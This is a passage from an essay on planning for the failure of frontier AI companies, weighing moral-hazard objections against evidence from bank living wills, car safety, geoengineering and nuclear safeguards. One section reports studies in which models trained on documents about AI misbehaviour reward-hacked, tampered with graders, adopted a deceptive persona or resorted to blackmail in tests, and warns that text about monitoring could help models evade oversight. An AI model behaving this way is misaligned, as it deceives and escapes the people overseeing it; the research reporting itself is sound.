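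A plan could avoid giving false comfort by listing the failures for which the company has no response. If the entry for loss of control over a superhuman system read "none known", directors would find it hard to be reassured by the rest of the document. Companies would probably resist publishing such an entry, but regulators could insist on seeing it, and anyone who took part in an exercise that went badly would also see that the company lacked a response.

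### A licence to keep building

Some critics think companies will use preparedness to justify continuing to develop AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. The labs might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had bypassed a model's safeguards, the labs might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that they needed to build a more intelligent one.

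*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, another part of the supplement, argues that a plan to avoid extinction is not a plan if it fails whenever the head of a lab refuses to cooperate. Most proposals for orderly failure would need at least some cooperation from the labs. A lab that took part could also point to its plan whenever anyone asked it to stop.

But labs have built frontier models for years without resolution plans, so lacking one has evidently not held them back. To show that a plan makes labs feel free to go ahead, critics would need an example of a release or training run that would not have happened without one. Such examples are hard to find because companies rarely explain which argument led to a decision.

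Some plans for failure are also plans for stopping. More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's former promise to keep its finances in a state where it could afford to pause was both a plan for failure and a way to slow down. Critics have more reason to be suspicious of a plan that covers how to restore service after a disaster but not when the company would stop training.

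### Could talk of collapse cause one?

Banks can fail because people expect them to fail, and an AI lab might too. If customers heard that Anthropic was preparing for insolvency, some might move to OpenAI. Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe its computing suppliers, giving the remaining customers and lenders more reason to worry. Employees might leave before their shares lost value. No one seems to have argued in print that failure plans would start a run on an AI lab, so this argument is also a reconstruction.

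The comparison with banks holds only in part. A depositor who leaves a failing bank too late may lose savings, whereas a customer who leaves a failing lab too late mostly loses time, and one with a tested fallback can wait. Lenders and employees have more to lose than customers and behave more like depositors.

Warnings about AI have not deterred investors. OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings while filing for share sales in June 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said the labs' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic later listed at a value of about $2 trillion, after publishing 93 pages of risks.

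This is only weak evidence about insolvency plans. Warning that a product might be too powerful can attract investors because it implies that the product is powerful, while warning that the company might run out of money has no such appeal.

Alarm can spread quickly. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that his warning drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that happening in the next decade above 10 per cent. Members of both parties in Congress expressed alarm, and several called for regulation. Axios describes a political reaction but doesn't mention customers or lenders leaving.

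A regulator could reduce the risk of a run by requiring every large lab to file a plan on the same day each year, because filing would then reveal nothing about a particular lab's finances. Putting a plan into action would still be news and would need careful timing.

### Waiting for a rival to fail

If a lab expects a competitor to collapse, it has a reason to stay in the race. Suppose it thinks a rival has a 20 per cent chance of failing this year, and that having a comparable model ready would then bring it $30 billion of revenue from the rival's customers. Keeping up therefore adds an average of $6 billion in revenue. More discussion of which lab will fail first may make the others more determined to outlast it.

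A lab may also race because it expects a rival to fail at safety. This argument about failure planning is again a reconstruction, but people in the industry have reasoned similarly. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have heard from people who claimed they were so scared of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they had to start their own frontier companies and get there first. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone partly because it feared that less careful developers would set the pace.

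These people distrusted their rivals without any resolution plan. A plan could even help, depending on who benefits from a collapse. If only labs with strong security could bid for a failed lab's weights, a developer hoping to buy them would have a reason to improve its security now. Labs that share crisis plans might also learn that their rivals are better prepared than they feared, or less prepared.

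### When exercises become lobbying

A lab's exercise for an AI disaster can turn into practice for handling the politics afterward, as some labs' private "day after" planning reportedly has. If a lab then lobbies successfully, it may escape rules that would have prevented the next disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the labs, likewise want people in governments around the world to be ready to use a minor AI catastrophe to win a ban on superintelligence. They point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. A crisis may therefore help whoever has prepared a demand, whether or not the demand fits what happened.

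Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a disaster may change nothing. Experts disagreed about whether COVID came from a laboratory, and the two think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus research. Yet in August 2025 that research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

Another group of philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, go further and propose letting accidents happen and using them to win a ban on dangerous AI research, as Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*. On this view, preventing accidents makes the public complacent. Preparing for accidents would presumably have the same effect, since a well-handled accident frightens fewer people.

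Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also object on practical grounds that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to use it convincingly.

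The organisers of a disaster exercise can limit, though not remove, the role of politics by deciding what counts as success. If hospitals, power companies and officials take part, and the organisers measure how quickly services return, a lab's lobbyists will have little role. A lab that rehearses alone, with its communications staff in charge, will probably improve at communications more than at disaster response.

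### Does writing about AI failure make models misbehave?

The last objection is that publishing scenarios of AI failure might help to cause such failures. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or escape. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote synthetic documents claiming that the company's Claude models often engage in reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of a task. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after it was trained on up to 150 million tokens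 (words or pieces of words) of this material, though one of the five models showed no increase. Documents claiming that Claude never engages in reward hacking lowered the largest model's rate from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent.

Hu and colleagues then gave one of the models more realistic post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to respond to people. This training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work, but some smaller effects remained.

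In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to control what material about AI was in each one's training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions that each offered a safe and a harmful course of action. Some questions covered situations from the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents had not drawn on.

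| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples did modest harm, and only in situations like those in the documents. Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, some models given such documents only near the end of initial training stayed worse after post-training.

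In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies to reason through problems but gave them no safety training. The documents still shifted answers to multiple-choice questions in the expected direction. Good and bad documents made no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted by itself. Both copies trained on the documents did as well as or better than the third in the conversation tests.

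Other evidence suggests the effect can also occur outside such experiments. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because its training data included the transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to stop this behavior.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests because its safety training had gaps, where it fell back on what it had learned earlier about AIs, most likely from science fiction. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This contrasts with OpenAI's result, perhaps because the documents were different.

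The documents in these experiments described how AI systems behave, whereas a corporate failure plan mostly describes debts, contracts, staff and buyers. A model that read about Norwell's lenders would learn little about how an AI is supposed to act. It would also take roughly 880 plans of 50,000 words (about 67,000 tokens) each to match the 59 million tokens that produced most of the change in the Anthropic experiment.

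AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar point about stories of AI disaster, calling any one of them a drop in the ocean. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks developers should clean their training data if the problem turns out to be serious, because nobody could stop the whole world from discussing AI risk. It was confident that post-training matters more than earlier training data, but it wrote before the 2026 experiments, which leave that partly open to question. Its remedy still works for a failure plan, since a developer can easily leave the plan out of its training data.

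A public library of scenarios about escaping models is closer to the text in the experiments. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by the first Anthropic study, concludes that most discussion of threats can stay public, but that people should keep a threat private if it hasn't been discussed publicly before, is hard to think of, or would be especially horrific. A registry could follow that rule and also include cases in which the AI could escape but reports the weakness instead.

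A more practical concern is that models could learn how a lab monitors them. Tice and colleagues note that text about monitoring a model's reasoning could help a model work out when people are observing it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that without such text a model would have to discover for itself how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. A crisis plan might well describe how a lab monitors its models, so the lab should keep that part of the plan away from them.

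## Whether a fallback makes people less careful

Psychologists, economists and nuclear safety researchers have studied whether people take less care when they have a fallback. They were not studying AI developers, and their results vary with the setting. People working alone for a small prize tried less hard after making a backup plan. Drivers seem to offset some of the benefit of a safer car by driving less carefully, though economists disagree about how much. People who read that scientists might cool the planet artificially stay about as willing to cut emissions as before.

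### Backup plans and effort

The most direct evidence for the critics comes from four experiments in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016). Participants unscrambled sentences to win a small reward. The researchers first asked some of them to think of another way to get what the reward would give them. In one experiment, students hoping to win an energy bar had to think of other ways to find free food on campus. Nobody had to act on the plan, so it took no time away from the task.

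| Participants | Reward | Sentences solved, no plan | Sentences solved, backup plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at a Midwestern university | An energy bar | 4.48 | 4.21 | −6% |
| 119 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.23 | 6.67 | −8% |
| 368 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.14 | 6.80 | −5% |
| 134 at a Northeastern university | $1 | 3.32 | 2.38 | −28% |

Fatigue doesn't explain the difference, because people who listed what they might do with five spare minutes did almost as well as those who went straight to the task. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan wanted the dollar 0.6 points less on a seven-point scale. Their weaker desire accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap in scores.

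The size of the effect is uncertain because several comparisons were only just statistically significant and one experiment produced a much bigger gap than the others. The finding needs a larger independent replication. The task also took only about ten minutes. Shin and Milkman surveyed 120 people at a train station about their real goals, and those with a backup plan reported putting in less effort. But people may make backup plans because they are already losing interest.

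In these experiments, a backup plan gave people another way to get what they wanted. Most resolution plans would not do that for the people running a lab, who want to build AI and make their shares valuable. A closer match would be a chief executive whose contract guarantees a large payment if the company collapses. Shin and Milkman also cite earlier research in which a second way of reaching the *same* goal made people more committed to it. By that reasoning, a second safeguard against theft of model weights would not necessarily make a security team less keen to prevent theft.

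### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He argued that drivers have a demand for risk, so a driver who feels safer drives more dangerously. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports that Peltzman found extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them, which is the break-even point in the earlier formula.

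Robertson cited other researchers' findings that seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefit seemed to far outweigh it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Chirinko and Harper's *Buckle up or slow down?* (1993) concluded that offsetting behaviour was large enough to matter, though they couldn't measure it precisely.

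Many of these economists worked from national totals, which don't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones driving worse. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

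Racing drivers are a more extreme case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded especially strongly to changes in how likely an accident was to kill them. Preparedness similarly reduces the harm a failure would do. Frontier developers also resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because they can use extra safety to move faster and win customers.

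Drivers therefore seem likely to offset some of the benefit of safety features by taking more risks, but estimates range from almost none of it to all of it. None of these studies concludes that safety features increased total deaths. In Peltzman's account, though, the features moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians, whom they did not protect. If a government promised to rescue a lab's owners, the owners would be in the drivers' position and the public in the pedestrians'.

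### Does hearing about a technical fix weaken support for cutting emissions?

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It would reduce some of the harm from greenhouse gases without removing them, so critics worry that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested whether reading about geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions. Of 2,284 Americans, some read a neutral account of geoengineering, some read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and some read about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers then asked about a carbon tax and plans to cut personal emissions, counted clicks on climate petitions,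 and let participants donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and further tests gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter.

Two other large experiments gave similar results. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports that reading about geoengineering did not change average support for cutting emissions among 2,509 US residents. If anything, participants became more likely to see climate change as a daunting problem that nobody could solve without those cuts. Merk and Wagner (2023) ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people and found that mentioning geoengineering did not change support for a large environmental charity, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme.

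Earlier results were more mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one American study in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, though how much depended on how the text described the technology. In two other studies, one American and one German, people became more willing to pay for cuts or to support a carbon tax. They also describe a climate disaster game in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected citizens to show it. Officials might therefore hold back a useful fallback because they wrongly expect it to make the public less careful.

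These experiments are good evidence about members of the public, who had little money at stake. They don't show how an oil company would behave if it expected geoengineering to protect its business, and a lab's managers are more like the oil company. The studies are mainly relevant to the worry that publishing a lab's plan would make voters complacent about prevention. A realistic plan probably wouldn't do so, though people may react differently to AI.

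### Sagan's argument about extra safeguards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for reasons that apply to many other safeguards.

An extra component can create a new way for the whole system to fail. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumes that the plane can fly on one engine, that each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that 40 per cent of failures disable every other engine, for instance by starting a fire. The 10 per cent figure is absurdly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. With one engine, the plane crashes 10 per cent of the time. A second engine reduces that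 to 8.2 per cent, but a third raises it to 11.5 per cent, which is worse than with one engine.

People, unlike engines, know when they have a backup and may leave the work to someone else. In August 2007, US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Sagan writes in *On the Brink* (The American Scholar) that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

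Sagan's third concern is that people take bigger risks when they trust a backup. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, four managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second seal in the booster would hold if the first failed. The cold weakened both seals. The official inquiry instead emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures that had led engineers to accept growing risks as normal.

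#### The Fermi 1 meltdown

Fermi 1 was a reactor in Michigan that cooled its fuel with liquid sodium. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that late in the design process someone worried that, after a meltdown, molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. The designers added six metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with zirconium, which has a high melting point.

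In June 1966 sensors showed that the sodium leaving one part of the core was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere. By August some readings were 40 to 47 per cent higher. Staff suspected faulty sensors, so they moved four fuel elements to see whether the high readings moved with them. They restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, with the reactor at about 15 per cent of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down.

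Two of the zirconium covers had come loose, and the flowing sodium had pushed them up against the bottom of the core. According to Touran (2022), they blocked 97 per cent of the coolant to two fuel elements, which partially melted. A device meant only to limit the damage from a meltdown had therefore caused a partial one. Staff decided that the guides served no useful safety purpose and removed them before restarting the reactor. Lochbaum thinks the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a cover broke loose.

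A lab could make a similar mistake. Suppose it gives an outside trustee a spare copy of its model weights, so that someone could keep serving customers if the lab collapsed. The copy would help in a bankruptcy, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

#### How often do extra safeguards backfire?

Cases like Fermi 1 show that a safeguard can backfire, but not how often this happens. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that nobody had public data on the strength of these effects. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed the rule so that each additional guard lowers it by a fixed proportion, and got very different results.

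| Effect of each additional guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| Reduces effectiveness by 15 per cent (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Reduces effectiveness by 5 per cent (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 97% | Over 99% |

Bunn also thinks adding guards could make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if they thought they could win. Staff at an AI lab may also try harder to contain a theft if they know what to do next and who will help.

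In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considers redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, to be of little relevance to nuclear security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found that hiring more guards could reduce security if it let terrorists infiltrate the force. Greater risk-taking alone did not make the simulated system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation shows that parts of Sagan's argument are coherent, but it can't show how real guards behave because it is built from his hypotheses.

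### How similar is an AI lab?

| Setting | Does the planner bear the loss? | Do the same people plan and prevent? | Is the plan public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup-plan experiments | Yes, all of it | Yes | No |
| Safer cars | Drivers bear part of it, people outside the car the rest | No, regulators require the features and drivers control the risk | Yes |
| Solar geoengineering | Each person bears a tiny share | Mostly not, since scientists study the fallback and the whole of society has to cut emissions | Yes |
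| Nuclear guards | Guards and owners bear part of it, the public the rest | Partly | Partly, since the size of attack they prepare for is secret |
| AI lab | Owners can lose what they invested, the public bears the rest | Partly, since a few security specialists are needed for both | The lab or its regulator decides |

A lab is most like the driver in terms of who bears the loss. Even people who bear the whole loss may not try their hardest, since participants in the backup-plan experiments stood to lose the entire prize and still tried less hard on average.

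Whether the backup-plan experiments apply depends on who writes the plan. They fit a head of security who both protects the weights and plans for their theft. They fit much less well if lawyers and finance staff write most of the plan. Publishing the plan lets customers, voters and legislators see it, and the geoengineering studies are more relevant to them. But keeping it from the public wouldn't stop the lab's own staff from relying on it, because they would still know about it.

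### Designing a plan that keeps people careful

Having a separate team write the plan might help. In the smaller online experiment, Shin and Milkman showed a third group a ready-made list of easy ways to save five minutes. These people solved 7.18 sentences on average, almost as many as those with no plan, while people who made their own plan solved 6.67. This is weak support, because it comes from one small study and the researchers say it is not an exact test. But if the security team and the planners each assume the other is dealing with theft, the lab could end up like the Air Force crews in 2007. The lab should therefore make one person responsible for prevention, whatever the plan contains.

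In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin instead suggests doing everything possible for the main goal before making a backup plan. This would be bad advice for a lab, because the work of preventing failure is never finished, and a plan written after the money has run out comes too late.

A lab could also refuse to count the plan as a reason to release a model. For example, its board could first decide whether the safeguards would be good enough without a fallback, and only then look at the response plan. A model that failed the first check would not be released, however good the plan was. Under this rule, the *Challenger* managers would have had to assess the first seal without relying on the second. That case offers only modest support for the rule, because why they approved the launch is disputed, but the rule would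 take little effort to adopt.

The case for checking whether each fallback creates a new danger is stronger because it doesn't depend on psychology, and Fermi 1 shows what can happen when designers miss such a danger. For the spare copy of the weights, the lab would compare the added chance of theft with the benefit to customers, and might decide to give the trustee money and instructions instead. Bunn recommends that outsiders design the exercises that test a guard force, since guards are unlikely to accept that they might be relying on each other to do the work. A lab's security team would probably find that equally hard to accept.

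Describing a plan's limits honestly has the best experimental support, which comes from the studies in which people read balanced accounts of geoengineering. But those studies measured public opinion, so they don't show that honest wording would restrain a board that wanted to release a model.

The economic case for a plan that wipes out shareholders is strong, and the same reasoning applies to cancelling executives' bonuses. The behavioural evidence is weaker. Shin and Milkman expect an unattractive backup plan to reduce effort less, but they didn't test that. The car studies are consistent with the case for making owners pay, but even drivers who might die in a crash seem to have taken some extra risk, so the threat of losing money may not be enough to keep owners careful. Banks offer more direct evidence, because only some of their owners have had reason to expect a rescue.

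## How failure plans have fared in banking and nuclear power

Large American banks have written plans for their own failure since 2012. Since about 1990, owners of American nuclear reactors have had to show how they will pay to dismantle them. Four large banks collapsed within eight weeks in the spring of 2023, which tested the banking plans.

### What a living will contains

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large financial companies to write plans explaining how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. Most of each plan is confidential, but the Federal Reserve Board (2025) publishes a summary.

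Under the failure plans of the eight largest US banks, the parent company would file for bankruptcy while its subsidiaries keep operating. The parent therefore has to know how much cash each subsidiary would need, and file while it can still provide it. Norwell, the invented AI developer, filed too late to do anything similar. According to *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a 2025 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, each plan must also cover who makes the decision, how essential operations continue, which businesses a buyer could take separately, and how the bank would unwind its trades.

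The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, both review each plan. If both agencies' boards agree that a weakness could make the plan unworkable, they call it a deficiency, and the bank generally has 90 days to fix it. A less serious weakness is called a shortcoming, and the bank can fix it in its next plan. If the boards disagree about which label fits, the milder one applies.

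GAO counted 20 deficiencies in the plans filed from 2013 to 2023, 18 of them in five plans from 2015. About 86 per cent of all weaknesses, mild and serious, came from the first three years. Officials told GAO that the plans had matured, which is probably right, but the banks had also had years to learn what examiners wanted to read. None of the eight banks has had to use its plan. In 2021, some plans from the next tier of banks still made optimistic assumptions about how much money would be available in a bankruptcy.

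### Whether investors believed the plans

A plan for failure might make a bank careless, but it could also do the opposite by making a government rescue less likely. If investors stopped expecting a rescue, they would demand a higher return for the extra risk. Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, looked for that change in 159 listed US banks between 2009 and 2016, of which 23 had to write living wills. They calculated what each bank paid for its funding every year:

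cost of capital = (E × cost of equity + B × cost of other debt + D × cost of deposits) ÷ (E + B + D)

E is the shareholders' money, D is deposits and B is everything else the bank has borrowed. The cost of equity is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what shareholders expect to earn. Cetorelli and Traina estimated it by finding the rate of return that would make analysts' profit forecasts worth the current share price.

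They then compared each of the 23 banks with a weighted blend of banks that had no such duty. They chose the weights so that the blend's cost of capital tracked the bank's before the duty began. Under this approach, called the synthetic control method, any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the duty. Regulators phased in the duty by bank size between July 2012 and December 2013, so a single outside event is less likely to explain the gap.

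The banks' cost of capital rose by an average of 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of their total funding costs, and rose most at the banks whose failure would have done the most damage. Shareholders demanded returns about 0.8 points higher, while depositors, whom the government already insured, demanded no more than before. This fits the idea that investors had come to see a rescue as less likely. Across all 23 banks, the increase comes to about $42 billion a year. Citigroup accounts for $14.2 billion of that, based on a rise of 0.76 points and assets of $1,874 billion. The banks also came to rely less on borrowing.

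The estimate has weaknesses. Over the same years, regulators introduced stress tests and tougher capital and liquidity rules for large banks, which could also have raised costs. A bank the size of JPMorgan Chase also has no good match. Before the duty began, the average bank with a living will had a market value of about $41 billion, against $9 billion for its blended counterpart. Three banks account for 71 per cent of the $42 billion. Cetorelli and Traina think their figure is, if anything, too low, because living wills should also make banks safer and so cheaper to fund.

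If the study's findings are correct, a credible plan for letting a company fail can reduce moral hazard. The effect might be smaller at an AI developer, whose investors have less reason to expect a rescue. The study also measures what investors believed, so it doesn't show that the plans would work.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion in assets and served technology start-ups and their investors. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

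The FDIC requires large banks to file a second plan, covering the practical details of taking over the bank itself. SVB filed its first only in December 2022, and the FDIC had not finished its review, which usually takes about four months. The staff who handle failed banks got access to the plan on 9 March, the day before the bank closed, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). The plan had no list of possible buyers for the whole bank and no details of crisis communications. SVB would probably have filed in 2019 if the FDIC had not suspended the requirement while it considered changing the rules. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had no plan on file because its first was due in June.

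The FDIC had also expected much more warning.

| | On watch | Close monitoring | Final preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDIC's planning timeline | 270 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 323 days | None | 1 day |
| Signature Bank | 345 days | None | 2 days |
| First Republic Bank | None | 48 days | 4 days |

In November 2022, an FDIC official said that a large regional bank would probably fail through a run, and fast. Staff had proposed a full simulation of a takeover, but the FDIC's divisions had not held it by March 2023. During the real takeovers, the divisions duplicated work and sent overlapping data requests to the failed banks' staff.

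Some of the FDIC's preparations worked well. It had templates for setting up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it runs until it finds a buyer, and an existing search programme quickly supplied chief executives for two bridge banks. It also gave thousands of employees retention packages. None of these measures depended on knowing which bank would fail, so they proved more useful than SVB's plan.

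Officials still had to use emergency powers to protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, because they feared the runs would spread. Shareholders lost their investments, and the FDIC estimated that covering uninsured deposits cost $15.8 billion, which it would recover from other banks.

### Credit Suisse

A plan for Credit Suisse's failure was ready, but officials chose not to use it. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive crisis work with foreign authorities in the summer of 2022. It valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order, and cut the time it needed to carry out the plan from at least a week to five days.

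Under the plan, shareholders would have lost everything, and more than CHF 50 billion of debt would have become new shares, a step called a bail-in. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March 2023 under new management, with core capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require.

On the Sunday, UBS agreed to buy the bank instead. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion, and an emergency decree removed the right of shareholders in both banks to vote on the deal. The government guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of losses once UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in new loans. Holders of about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskier bonds lost their entire investment, although shareholders normally bear losses before bondholders do. By August, Credit Suisse had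 repaid the government-backed loans and UBS had given up the guarantee.

The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in so soon after the American bank failures would spread panic, and they doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse. Staff at the US securities regulator also saw legal problems with converting bonds held by Americans. But when the Financial Stability Board talked to 13 large investors that July, most said they had expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's problems were specific to that bank. The panic might therefore have been milder than officials feared, though there is no way to test this.

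The Board concluded that the international framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. But the Board was judging its own standard, and a plan that officials hesitate to use in a crisis is at best a partial success. FINMA did say it would have used the plan if the merger talks had failed, which probably strengthened the government's position in them. The preparations also supplied a draft law for the emergency loans. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* quotes Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, as saying that resolution planning "cannot replace supervision".

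### What American regulators changed afterwards

The FDIC first asked banks for more planning. Its 2024 rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions*, called for full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with between $50 billion and $100 billion.

Travis Hill, who now leads the FDIC, thinks this was the wrong lesson. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), he argues that bridge banks are costly because customers leave and the bank loses value while the FDIC looks for a buyer. He would rather the FDIC prepare to sell a failed bank over a weekend, and to run it briefly if no buyer appears. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped asking banks to analyse hypothetical failures and waived its test of whether a plan was credible.

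In June 2026 the FDIC proposed making those changes permanent and cutting more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). The proposal would exempt 16 of the 48 banks the rule covers. The rest would supply practical facts, such as a map of their computer systems and the time of day they stop processing payments. That month Hill said he was sceptical of "lengthy narrative plans", the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The consultation closed on 31 August. The separate living wills under the Dodd-Frank Act remain in force, though Hill is considering changes to those too.

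Hill's approach fits much of what happened in 2023, when the FDIC needed current data and a list of buyers more than a narrative of how SVB might fail. This is a reason for caution about Mengesha's registry, because its library of scenarios resembles the material the FDIC wants to drop. But most bank failures end in some kind of sale, while an AI developer's failures could vary much more, so imagining them beforehand may be worth the effort.

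The proposal would also end the FDIC's tests of whether banks can carry out their plans, although Hill spoke in favour of such testing in October 2025. A parallel proposal would adjust what banks pay for deposit insurance if they can quickly give bidders and the FDIC the records they need. That would reward the ability to act, which SVB lacked.

### Paying for a reactor's end while it still runs

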